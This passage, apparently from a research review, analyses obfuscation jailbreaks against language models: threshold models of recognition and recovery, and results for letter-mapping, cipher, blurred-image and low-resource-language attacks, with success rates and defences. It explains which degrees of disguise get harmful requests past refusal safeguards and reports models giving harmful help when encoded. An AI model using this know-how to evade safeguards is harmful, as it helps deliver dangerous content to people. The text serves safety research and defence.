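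The argument therefore depends on the assumption that language models split difficult requests and do not check the parts. Shang and colleagues base this assumption on their reading of earlier jailbreak research, in which language models did not seem to examine a complex request a second time for malicious intent. They attribute the splitting to the language model's "internal logic" but did not look for it inside a language model, and they give no rule for how many parts a request has or where one ends. Without such a rule, the assumption can be made to fit almost any result, because one can say that the language model split a harmful request if the request succeeds, and that perhaps it did not if the request produces nonsense.

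The assumption also has the odd implication that a language model refuses a plain harmful sentence when it is the whole request, but answers it when it is one part of a confusing request. The model can evidently read the sentence in both cases, since it answers it in the second. Shang and colleagues offer no mechanism to explain why it would check for harm only in the first.

The second function has no toxicity check, so it implies that a language model never refuses a request above τ, however harmful. The team's experiments partly test this. They tried two kinds of disguise on four language models, using 520 harmful requests. The models still refused 11% of the requests on average under one kind and 26% under the other. Those requests may have been below τ, or the models may have checked the parts. The team did not measure τ, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

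They did not measure θ either. They scored their prompts and the responses with a Google toxicity tool, but most scores fell between 0 and 0.1, which leaves little basis for placing a threshold. The disguised prompts had average ASRs of 72% and 66%, compared with 60% for an existing hand-written jailbreak. Many mechanisms other than a threshold could produce this increase. They had also selected the disguised prompts from a larger pool, which would tend to raise the ASR whatever the mechanism.

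### What the obfuscation function measures

Shang and colleagues introduce Ob(*t*) without giving a formula. They later define it as the edit distance between the syntax trees of the original and altered sentences. A syntax tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammar, here written out as a string.

The response function requires a score for how hard a text is to understand, but the later definition measures how far a sentence's grammar differs from that of another sentence. An unaltered sentence therefore scores zero, even if it is convoluted or harmful. Such a harmful sentence always falls below τ, so under the response function the language model always answers it when it is one of the parts.

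The paper's main theoretical result follows almost directly from this definition. Shang and colleagues score success by the similarity between the actual response and the answer that the harmful part would get. They assume that the confusing part produces no text, so the two are identical and the similarity is 1, which they describe as a perfect jailbreak. If the confusing part does produce text, the score becomes the harmful answer's share of the total length. A harmful answer of 300 words with 100 words of nonsense would score 0.75. The calculation shows what the output would look like if the assumptions were true, but adds no evidence for them.

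*Upper bounds on the average edit distance between two random strings* (2024) includes the rule that the edit distance between joined strings is at most the sum of the distances between their parts. It can be much less, so the claim that obfuscation adds up across sentences is also wrong as a general rule. For example, suppose "penguins eat fish today" and "seals rest" are changed to "penguins eat fish" and "today seals rest". Counted in words, the first change is one deletion and the second is one insertion, for a sum of two. But both pairs join to form "penguins eat fish today seals rest", so the distance between the joined texts is zero.

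This error has little effect on the main argument, in which Shang and colleagues join an altered harmless sentence to an unaltered harmful one. Distances add up exactly in that case, because appending the same text to two strings doesn't change the distance between them. This still assumes that the syntax tree of the joined text is the two separate trees placed one after the other, and a parser may analyse the joined text differently.

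A more serious problem is that a total grows with the length of the text. If each sentence has three edits, seven sentences have 21, which exceeds a threshold of 20. The response function then implies that the language model can no longer check the text for harm, even though no sentence is harder to read than the first. Dividing by length would fix this, since seven sentences with the same rate of edits have that rate together, but the measure would no longer be additive.

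### Two thresholds and an interval

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Babel*, separate the two events that Shang and colleagues combine. Their starting point is evidence that refusal depends on a small number of a language model's components, so a safety mechanism might miss content that the rest of the language model understands. They assume that each request *q* has its own recognition threshold, recovery threshold and vulnerable interval:

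$$\mathcal{I}_q = (a_q, b_q)$$

The obfuscation degree is the distance between the BERT embeddings of the original request and its disguised version. In this model, unlike the single-threshold model, an undivided request can succeed.

The interval model assumes that a single number can locate every disguise, that each threshold is sharp, that *a* is smaller than *b*, and that the language model complies throughout the range between them. Wang and colleagues accept that the last assumption is only approximately true. BERT's vectors do not match those of the language model under test, so some requests inside the estimated interval fail. Wang and colleagues argue that these exceptions matter little in large samples.

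The threshold model is based on an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o inputs that each contained a harmless request and a harmful one. When they altered only a few characters of the harmful request, GPT-4o refused to answer even the harmless one. As they altered more characters, it gradually began to answer the harmless request. They conclude that the safety mechanism no longer detected the harm while the language model still understood the text.

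Only the first half of that conclusion follows. The return of harmless answers suggests that the harmful request had stopped triggering refusal, which is evidence for a recognition threshold. But GPT-4o could answer the harmless request without understanding the harmful one, and might have ignored the altered text as gibberish. The same result could occur if *a* equalled *b*, or if comprehension failed first. Showing that *a* is smaller than *b* would require evidence that GPT-4o could still work out the harmful task at the degree where the refusals stopped.

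The gap between *a* and *b* is therefore an assumption, and Wang and colleagues present it as one. They estimate both bounds when testing a language model, taking *a* from the most heavily disguised request that it still refused and *b* from the most lightly disguised one that drew a harmless reply, after removing outliers. No separate data confirm these working estimates, which also depend on the number of tests. More results can only raise the estimate of *a* and lower that of *b*, so the estimated interval shrinks unless outlier removal happens to compensate, even though the language model's behaviour has not changed. The threshold model's fit to data on repeated attempts does not confirm the estimates either, because that fit depends on the chance of landing inside the interval and not on where the interval lies.

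### A model with no failure to understand

The upper threshold is what makes harmful answers fall again under heavy disguise. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, offer a model without one. They suppose that a language model treats each prompt *x* as expressing either a harmless concept, *z*₊, or a harmful one, *z*₋. The probability of a response *r* is then

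$$P(r \mid x) = P(r \mid x, z_+)\,P(z_+ \mid x) + P(r \mid x, z_-)\,P(z_- \mid x).$$

Suppose the language model answers 95% of the prompts that it treats as harmless and 2% of those that it treats as harmful. If a disguise raises the probability of the harmless concept from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of prompts answered rises from 11% to 86%. In this mathematical model, more disguise can raise that share to 95% but never lower it. Huang and colleagues sort responses only into refusals and non-refusals, so a confused reply to an unreadable prompt counts as a non-refusal, just as harmful help does. The mathematical model would need a third concept, for prompts that the language model cannot interpret, to produce an upper limit on how much disguise works.

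Their data also show that a language model can still recognize a disguised request. In a plot of the internal representations of Llama2-7b, a small open language model, harmful requests in obscure wording stayed among the plainly worded harmful ones. They moved much further away only when the prompts also contained other jailbreak techniques. For single requests, obscure wording apparently never reached this model's recognition threshold.

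### A smooth version of the two thresholds

Sharp thresholds for individual requests can produce a smooth curve for a whole set. Suppose three requests succeed only when the degree of obfuscation is in the intervals (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.7), respectively. One request succeeds at 0.25, two at 0.35, all three at 0.45, two at 0.55 and one at 0.65. Over many requests, the success rate would rise and fall gradually.

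The following formula describes such a curve. It is an illustration and not a published model, and nobody has fitted it to data. *R*(*x*) is the logistic recovery curve, and *D*(*x*) is the share of requests that a safeguard recognises at degree *x*:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = R(x)\,\bigl(1 - D(x)\bigr)$$

Recognition follows a curve of the same shape and steepness, with *a* in place of *b*:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(k(x - a))}$$

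The combined formula assumes that recognition always leads to refusal and that the language model answers every request that it recovers without recognising the harm. With *k* = 20, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, it gives these values:

| Obfuscation degree *x* | Recovered, *R*(*x*) | Recognised, *D*(*x*) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
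| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The curve depends on *k* as well as on the thresholds *a* and *b*. With *k* = 5 and the same *a* and *b*, the share of harmful answers at 0.45 is only 46%, and 17% of undisguised requests succeed. Reporting only *a* and *b* would therefore give two very different language models the same description.

If the model never recognizes the request as harmful, *D*(*x*) is zero at every degree of disguise and the formula reduces to *R*(*x*), which only falls. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, saw this difference in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They scrambled harmful images to different degrees. A safety-trained version of the open model LLaVA-1.5 gave no harmful answers to the clear images, some to mildly scrambled ones and fewer to heavily scrambled ones. Standard versions often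 complied with the clear images, and scrambling mostly made them comply less. Harmful answers therefore rise with disguise only if a safeguard works on the undisguised request.

### Why dependence matters

If *a* and *b* are both 0.45, the interval has no width, but the formula still gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at *x* = 0.45. The result can be above zero because the curves overlap, but multiplying the two shares to get exactly 0.25 is correct only if recovery and recognition are independent.

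Of 100 requests at this degree, the language model recovers 50 and the safeguard recognises 50. If these are the same 50, the safeguard catches every request the model understands, and there are no harmful answers. If the events are independent, the safeguard catches 25 of the recovered requests and the other 25 succeed. If the safeguard recognises only the requests that the model cannot read, all 50 recovered requests succeed. Both curves and their thresholds are the same in all three cases.

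In general, *R* and *D* limit the share of harmful answers but do not determine its exact value. At least *R* − *D* of the requests must be recovered without recognition, or zero if *R* − *D* is negative. The share is at most the smaller of *R* and 1 − *D*. The next table shows these limits halfway between the thresholds, at *x* = 0.45 with *k* = 20.

| *a* | *b* | Lowest possible share | Share if independent | Highest possible share |
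|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

When *a* is far below *b*, dependence makes almost no difference, because the language model recovers nearly every request and the safeguard recognises almost none. As the thresholds move closer together, dependence determines most of the outcome, so a developer who has nearly closed the interval learns little from the positions of *a* and *b* alone.

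The earlier product of recovery and answering needs no assumption of independence, because its second factor counts only recovered requests. Zhou and colleagues split that factor in two. For a disguise of strength *s*,

$$A(s) = I(s)\,[1 - r(s)]\,q(s).$$

*A* is the probability of harmful help, and *I* is the probability that the language model retains enough of the harmful intent. The refusal rate *r* covers only requests whose intent is retained, and *q* is the share of understood, unrefused requests that get specific harmful help rather than a vague or off-topic answer. If *I* is 0.9, *r* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.7, then *A* is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. The smooth version above sets *q* to 1 and replaces *r* with *D*, the recognition rate among all requests.

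Zhou and colleagues use calculus to find where success peaks. More disguise helps an attacker as long as the proportional gain from fewer refusals exceeds the combined proportional losses in understanding and answer quality. If a slightly stronger disguise raises 1 − *r* by 5% and lowers *I* by 2% and *q* by 1%, success rises by about 2%. Success peaks where the gain equals the combined losses. This condition does not require sharp thresholds or depend on why refusals weaken first.

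Experiments with scrambled images tested the trade-off on commercial language models. GPT-4o-mini refused 84% of requests with clear images and 68% at the second of four scrambling levels, while its accuracy at judging whether requests were harmful barely changed, from 38.8% to 37.9%. GPT-5's refusal rate fell at every level, from 98% to 85%. The average harmfulness of its responses, as scored by another language model, rose from 1.45 to 2.24 at the first level and then fell to 1.73 at the last. Refusals kept declining during that fall, so understanding or answer quality must have declined too.

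These results suggest that refusal weakens before comprehension, at least for images. But Zhou and colleagues measured understanding and refusal with separate questions and averaged each over many requests. They did not report whether refusals disappeared on the same requests that the model still understood, so the results don't show how the two events depend on each other. GPT-5's accuracy at judging harm also rose from 6% on clear images to 22% on lightly scrambled ones, so that score probably doesn't measure understanding directly.

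In text experiments by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered 96% of harmful tasks written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and 94% of the same tasks written in formal logic notation. It gave harmful help with 3% of the first set and 52% of the second. Dividing these rates by the recovery rates gives about 3% and 56%. A recovery curve could not predict this difference because the recovery rates are nearly equal.

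How well some safeguards recognize a disguised harmful request clearly depends on whether the language model can decode it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on requests related to biological harm written in five ciphers. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. When the language model could not read the ciphers, the probes scored only about 57% to 67%. After researchers trained the language model to read them, an existing probe could detect the harmful requests reliably without retraining.

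If the safeguard recognises a request only after the language model recovers it, the share of harmful answers is exactly *R* − *D*, the lowest possible value when *D* is at most *R*. Even then, the share is zero only if the safeguard recognises every harmful request that the language model recovers.

### Closing the interval

With sharp thresholds, a defender closes the vulnerable interval by making *a* at least as large as *b* for every request. Making the language model worse at reading disguised text would lower *b*, but it would also hurt people who make typos or work with encoded data. Refusing all heavily disguised text would also stop harmful answers, but the harm gap would be zero for the refused texts, as it was when Mistral-7B refused every prompt in the bold mathematical alphabet. Among other defences, Shang and colleagues suggest rejecting vague or ambiguous requests, though they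 acknowledge that this might block legitimate complex ones.

Defenders can instead raise *a* by training the language model on disguised harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues trained a small open vision-language model on 500 examples of harmful text displayed in an image. On 50 new requests with the same disguise, the ASR fell from 48% to 2%. It fell from 60% to 26% for a related disguise that varied the appearance of the text, but only from 50% to 32% for scrambled images. The tests were small and the scrambled images came from a different set of requests, but the uneven results suggest that training may close the interval for one disguise but not for others, so defenders cannot treat *a* as a single value.

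When the curves are gradual, equal thresholds are not enough unless recognition accompanies every recovery. If *k* is 20, keeping harmful answers below 1% at every degree of obfuscation requires *a* to exceed *b* by about 0.22 when recognition and recovery are independent, and by about 0.46 in the worst case. A defender may therefore gain more from linking recognition to recovery than from moving the thresholds apart.

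One way to link them is to work out what a request means before checking it for harm. *SAID* (2025) describes a defence in which the language model first extracts the core intents of a prompt, then tests each one separately and rejects the original prompt if any triggers a refusal. Shang and colleagues similarly propose checking each part of a request, which would add the toxicity test that their second function lacks. In their model, a harmful part would then always lead to refusal or nonsense.

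*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) examines a related approach for requests encoded in text or images, which recovers the hidden text and screens it. This approach has nothing to transcribe or decode when an image persuades without readable text. For *SAID*, the remaining danger is that the language model interprets a prompt one way during the check and another way when it answers. Recovering the request during the check would then not guarantee that the check recognizes the task the model carries out.

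## Experiments that vary the difficulty of an encoding

The threshold models predict that harmful answers rise and then fall as a disguise gets heavier. To test this, researchers need a disguise they can make harder to decode in small steps without changing the request. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) uses letter mappings, which replace letters of the alphabet with other letters or with numbers. Every mapping is one-to-one, so a reader who knows it can recover the exact text. If a language model fails to understand the encoded text, the cause is therefore the model's limited ability.

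### Dispersion

The dispersion of a mapping is the number of letters of the alphabet that it changes, which anyone can count without running a model. It ranges from 0 for plain text to 26 when every letter changes.

Dispersion depends only on the mapping, so two mappings with the same dispersion can change different amounts of a message. Swapping only E and N gives a dispersion of 2 and alters eight of the 34 characters in "What does a penguin eat in winter?" Swapping only Q and Z also gives a dispersion of 2 but leaves the question unchanged. These differences should largely even out over many random mappings, but for a single request dispersion is a rough guide to how much of the text has changed.

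Huang and colleagues varied dispersion on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two inexpensive models of the time. They tried each of 35 harmful requests up to six times. At low dispersion, both models mostly gave stock refusals. As dispersion increased, refusals fell to zero, and the models more often gave incoherent replies or unhelpful ones that usually just repeated the input. Harmful answers peaked at middling dispersions and then fell to zero.

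This pattern, including the kind of failure on each side of the peak, is what two separate thresholds would produce. Mistral-7B refused text that it could not decode, but the two models here stopped refusing once they could no longer read the text. Their refusals at low dispersion therefore probably depended on the content.

The upper end of the curve is harder to interpret because the models had to reply in the same code. A model might understand a request but produce jumbled text because it cannot write in the code, so harmful answers could stop at a difficulty well below the recovery threshold. The labels for harmful answers are also more reliable than the rest, because people checked every answer that an automatic judge marked as harmful, while GPT-4o-mini alone sorted the other replies into refusals, incoherent replies and unhelpful ones.

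The success rates were high for 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help with 86.3% of 320 requests when Huang and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts at each, and GPT-4o did so with 59.1% when they allowed up to 40. Developers have since replaced both models, and the mappings were chosen to suit each one, so the shape of the curve is of more lasting interest than these figures.

### General knowledge and the quadratic fits

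Huang and colleagues also translated questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, into the same kinds of code. Scores fell steadily as dispersion rose, and fell further when each letter became a longer string of digits. The scores therefore gave them a second measure of difficulty, based on how much of its ability a model retains under a given mapping.

They plotted the attack success rate against this score, *m*, and fitted a quadratic curve for each model:

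$$\mathrm{ASR} = c_0 + c_1 m + c_2 m^2$$

If *c*₂ is negative, the curve peaks at *m* = −*c*₁/(2*c*₂). For an invented model with *c*₀ = −91.25, *c*₁ = 5.5 and *c*₂ = −0.05, and both scores in per cent, the ASR peaks at 60% when the exam score is 55% and is 40% when the exam score is 35% or 75%. At an exam score of 20%, the formula gives an impossible ASR of −1.25%.

A quadratic can locate a peak, but it is not derived from the threshold models. Its curve is symmetrical around the peak, although refusal need not weaken at the same rate as comprehension. It also cannot fit the flat stretches in the data, where the mappings were so hard that almost nothing succeeded. The fits therefore support a rise and fall but do not favour any particular explanation of it.

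Within a family, the more capable model had a higher peak and reached it at a higher exam score. Huang and colleagues concluded that greater ability makes a model more vulnerable to this kind of disguise, and that some codes too hard for the models of 2024 would work on later ones. The evidence for the first claim comes from a few models in each family, and the prediction about later models depends on safety training not improving at the same time.

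Gemini models were an exception, as their ASR kept rising as the mappings became easier. The smooth two-threshold model can produce this pattern if the safeguard rarely detects even a lightly disguised request. Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested letter mappings on three small open models with 100 harmful requests. On Mistral-7B, the highest attack success rate was 81% when no letters changed and 28% at any higher dispersion they tried. The figures were 52% and 4% for Qwen3-0.6B, and 17% and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. As with the weakly guarded vision-language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the disguise mostly made requests harder to read. However, Maple and colleagues tested no dispersion between 0 and 8, so they could have missed a peak in attack success there for a small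 model that stops understanding the text at low dispersion.

### Filters of differing ability

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues placed filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without filters, the model gave harmful help with 73.8% of requests in up to six attempts. They expected a filter to work only if it was as capable as the model it protected, in line with the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues had called for. They built filters from three models, had each filter check inputs and outputs, and also sent 100 harmless requests in the same code.

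| Model used as filter | Effect on harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ASR fell by 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | ASR fell to near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ASR fell by 10 points | 0% |

The Haiku filter blocked almost every encoded request, harmful or not. The Sonnet filter matched its target in ability and never blocked a harmless request, but it caught barely more harmful ones than GPT-4o-mini did. Greater ability mainly reduced false alarms. The ten-point fall may understate the Sonnet filter's effect, since a request counted as a success if any one of six attempts got through, but matching the target's ability was clearly not enough.

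### Mismatched generalization or computational overload

On the mismatched-generalization account, a model can fail to refuse a coded request because safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can read. Huang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, computational overload. A model that receives a coded request has to decode it, work out an answer, encode the reply and judge whether the request is harmful, all with limited computation. If the code is hard enough, decoding and encoding use up computation needed to judge the request.

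Both explanations predict the rise in harmful answers, so the curve cannot be used to distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when decoding becomes easy. If overload is the cause, practice with harmless text in the code should free capacity and restore refusals. If mismatched generalization is the cause, such practice will not help and may increase harmful answers, because the model gets better at reading the code without learning to refuse requests written in it.

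In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on text encoded with an unfamiliar letter substitution. The model initially scored zero on three standard exams in this code and gave no harmful answers in it. They then trained it on harmless material in the code. Afterwards, it solved 64.3% of maths problems in code and 67.0% in plain text, so decoding seemed to reduce its accuracy very little. But it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of harmful requests in code, compared with 1.7% in plain text.

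This result favours mismatched generalization, although the training complicates the interpretation. Every coded example showed the model answering, so it may have learned to always answer text in this code. Li and colleagues did not retrain Gemini 3 Flash, so its results avoid that problem. Its maths score changed by only two percentage points in code, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from zero to 12.0%. A defender of the overload explanation could reply that judging harm needs some capacity that maths problems do not measure, but would then have to say what that capacity is and how to detect its loss.

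The best evidence for overload comes from images of text. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, showed models 770 harmful requests as images and lowered the resolution in steps. Harmful answers were most common at intermediate resolutions. They were uncommon at high resolutions, where the models read nearly everything, and almost absent at the lowest, where the models could read almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful answers to the requests as ordinary text, but it answered 42.9% of them at the resolution that produced the most harmful answers, while still transcribing 92% of characters correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 12.7% as ordinary text and 32.5% at its own worst resolution, where it transcribed 85% of characters correctly.

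Blurred English is not a new language or code, so it is less obvious that safety training would fail to cover it. Song and colleagues attribute the peak to "cognitive overload", which is essentially the same idea as computational overload. They also report that the models refused again when made to transcribe the text first, then assess its safety, and only then respond. That remedy should work under either explanation, because it gives the model more room to judge the request and also turns a blurred image into plain text, the form in which the model learned to refuse.

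There is good evidence that disguises use up some of a model's capacity. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them using ciphers, affected Claude models' scores on five science benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual score on average, while Opus 4.6, with the most reasoning allowed, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding and reasoning may compete for the same capacity, but they did not test this.

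A model that gets worse at science questions under an encoding may still be able to judge harm. If overload were the main cause of harmful answers, a code of fixed difficulty should become less effective as models improve, even without new safety training. Comparing released models can't test this prediction, because developers improve both ability and safety training between versions. On present evidence, mismatched generalization explains more of the results on letter codes than overload does, though overload may add to the effect when decoding is hard.

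### Comprehension as a predictor of harmful answers

Whichever explanation is right, harmful answers should stop when the model can no longer follow the text. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to their letter code. They used versions of Llama3-8B trained partly on harmful examples, so the rates of harmful answers start high. The table compares those rates with the share of coded maths problems the models solved.

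| Error rate | Deletions: maths / harmful | Substitutions: maths / harmful | Insertions: maths / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% / 64% | 60% / 64% | 60% / 66% |
| 10% | 52% / 54% | 50% / 53% | 55% / 67% |
| 15% | 41% / 52% | 46% / 37% | 35% / 58% |
| 20% | 19% / 18% | 18% / 30% | 10% / 61% |
| 30% | 2% / 6% | 11% / 7% | 0% / 45% |
| 40% | 1% / 1% | 3% / 1% | 0% / 36% |

With deletions and substitutions, the recovery threshold estimated from harmless maths problems predicts quite accurately where harmful answers become uncommon. Maths scores and harmful answers both fell below half of their starting values between error rates of 15% and 20%. MMLU scores would have placed the threshold too low, because they fell by half between 10% and 15%.

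The prediction fails for insertions. At an error rate of 30%, the model solved almost no maths problems but still gave harmful answers to 45% of requests. Insertions keep all the original characters, so the model could perhaps still get the gist of a request when it could no longer extract exact numbers. Training on harmful examples may also have made the model produce harmful text when it understood little of the request. In either case, a maths score near zero does not guarantee that harmful answers have stopped.

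The connection is even looser across models. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 50 harmful requests and recorded how often each model decoded the text and how often it gave a harmful reply. The table shows three well-known encodings, including leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, as in "p3nguin".

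| Model | Base64: decoded / harmful | ROT13: decoded / harmful | Leetspeak: decoded / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% / 10% | 98% / 24% | 92% / 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% / 46% | 0% / 2% | 92% / 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% / 44% | 0% / 28% | 72% / 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 16% | 0% / 6% | 6% / 72% |

GPT-4o decoded nearly all the requests written in common encodings such as ROT13, but gave harmful replies to few of them. Handa and colleagues think that safety training covered these encodings. In support of this, GPT-4o decoded 98% of requests in a code they invented, about the same share as for ROT13, but gave harmful replies to 40%. Mismatched generalization would predict this difference in refusals between codes that the model understands about equally well.

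Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to more requests than it decoded. This is probably because Handa and colleagues counted a request as decoded only if the model recovered the sentence, while a few recognisable words can be enough to guess the task. The model also had weak safeguards even without the encoding, giving harmful replies to 66% of the same requests in plain text when they were accompanied by a sentence that encouraged compliance.

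Decoding rates can also mislead when researchers measure them on harmful text, because a model may refuse to decode text it has understood. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked models only to decode. Averaged over four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions. Their results also suggest that codes shouldn't be ranked by how hard they look to people. They classed both the Caesar cipher and Bacon's cipher, which spells each letter as a pattern of two symbols, as easy. Claude's decoding score was 0.99 on the Caesar cipher but 0.07 on Bacon's, which breaks text into almost eight times as many tokens.

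### Fixed disguises on 2026 models

Rivasseau (September 2026) reported in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer models still refuse harmful requests when the difficulty of the encoding is below a threshold, which depends on the model.

Well-known disguises now rarely work on the models that researchers have tested most heavily. The red-team study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) looked for weaknesses in models by applying six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 harmful requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that it was. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 80 such answers (0.17%), and Claude Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%).

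These percentages are shares of attempts, whereas the attack success rate is a share of requests. If each success came from a different request, the attack success rate was 1.0% against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. The true rates may be lower, because several disguises could have succeeded with the same request. But the study may also have missed some harmful answers, because the judges saw only those that an automatic scorer had flagged. Even so, the rates are far below those of 2024.

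That is strong evidence that these two models handle these six disguises, but much weaker evidence that the vulnerable interval has closed. Franco tested each disguise at only one strength, so success could still peak somewhere between plain text and the version tested. Some of the six change the request's framing instead of encoding it, for example by presenting it as an encyclopedia article, so the pooled rate is weak evidence about encodings in particular.

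The study also did not measure comprehension, so we cannot tell from its low success rates whether models understood the requests and refused them, failed to decode them, or refused encoded text indiscriminately. Capable models can probably read most of the common encodings, so failure to decode is unlikely for those. Indiscriminate refusal remains possible, and it could also explain why the small open models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused 91% to 99% of encoded harmful requests.

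Other results from 2026 suggest that the interval probably hasn't closed for disguises in general. The letter substitution that raised harmful answers from Gemini 3 Flash to 43.0% was deliberately unlike ordinary ciphers, so safety training was less likely to have covered it. Gemini 3 Flash comes from a different developer, so this result doesn't show how Fable 5 would respond. But Franco also tried attacks in which another model kept rewording a request after seeing the replies. Disguises that adapt to the target in this way find weaknesses that a fixed list misses, and these attacks succeeded with 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

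Protection can also change between model versions. Franco did not run the fixed disguises on Fable 5.1, but a single attempt at persuasive rewording succeeded for 7.6% of requests on that model, up from 0.4% on Fable 5, although the two tests used different attacker models to write the prompts. To show that an interval has closed, researchers would need to run a sweep like Huang and colleagues' 2024 one on each current model, using unfamiliar codes and sending matched harmless requests at every step.

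## Telling failure to understand from refusal

An attack success rate near zero fits at least three situations. The disguise may be light enough for a safeguard to recognise the request, it may be too heavy for the model to understand, or there may be no level of disguise that evades the safeguard and is still understandable to the model. Someone who knows only the rate can't tell whether a heavier disguise, a lighter one, or neither would succeed more often.

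Two studies from autumn 2026 provide some of the information needed to tell failure to understand from refusal. Jiang and colleagues recorded whether each response showed that the model had taken up the harmful task. Zhang and colleagues sent harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones.

### Equal success rates, unequal understanding

Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same 105 harmful tasks in plain English and in six disguises: Toki Pona, Zulu, Yoruba, a Caesar cipher, formal logic notation and words drawn with keyboard characters. In plain English, every model recovered at least 97% of the tasks but gave harmful help with fewer than 3%, so the low attack success rate (ASR) there does reflect refusal.

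GPT-4o's ASR was 2.9% (three of 105 tasks) in both Toki Pona and the Caesar cipher, but its UR was 15.2% (16 tasks) in Toki Pona and 96.2% (101 tasks) in the cipher. If every harmful answer came from a recovered task, GPT-4o gave harmful help on 19% of recovered tasks (3/16) in Toki Pona and 3% (3/101) in the cipher. If it had understood every task and been just as willing to answer, its ASR would have been about 19% in Toki Pona and about 3% in the cipher.

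The 19% depends on only three answers, and it would be 13% if one of them had come from a task that GPT-4o had not recovered. The table below repeats the division for the other models. Each cell shows UR, then ASR, then ASR as a share of UR, all in per cent.

| Model | Toki Pona | Caesar cipher | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2 / 2.9 / 19 | 96.2 / 2.9 / 3 | 94.3 / 52.4 / 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 / 56.2 / 78 | 100 / 1.9 / 2 | 88.6 / 49.5 / 56 |
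| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.8 / 9.5 / 38 | 68.6 / 6.7 / 10 | 87.6 / 56.2 / 64 |
| Qwen3-Max | 41.0 / 28.6 / 70 | 99.0 / 0 / 0 | 96.2 / 24.8 / 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3 / 40.0 / 74 | No output | 58.1 / 18.1 / 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3 / 13.3 / 40 | No output | 41.0 / 6.7 / 16 |

Models that could read the Caesar cipher rarely helped with harmful requests written in it, perhaps because safety training covers such a well-known code. GPT-4o read formal logic about as well as the cipher but gave harmful help far more often, so failure to understand prevented very few harmful answers in either condition.

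The high shares for Toki Pona are harder to interpret. A translation may replace a harmful term with a neutral phrase, so the task a model recovers could sound milder than the original. Some of the extra compliance may come from that softening rather than from a safeguard's failure to read the language.

### Making the same request clearer

Jiang and colleagues also translated the Toki Pona requests back into English in three increasingly explicit versions, without restoring details lost in the Toki Pona. A harmless request treated the same way might first read "Write this: a way of giving money to a house person to sleep there some nights." The second version would clarify the roles, as in "Explain a way to pay a homeowner so that you can sleep there for some nights." The third would name the activity, as in "Explain how to rent a holiday home."

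| Model | UR, first version | UR, second version | UR, third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | 78.1% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.4% | 75.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.8% | 95.2% | 99.0% |

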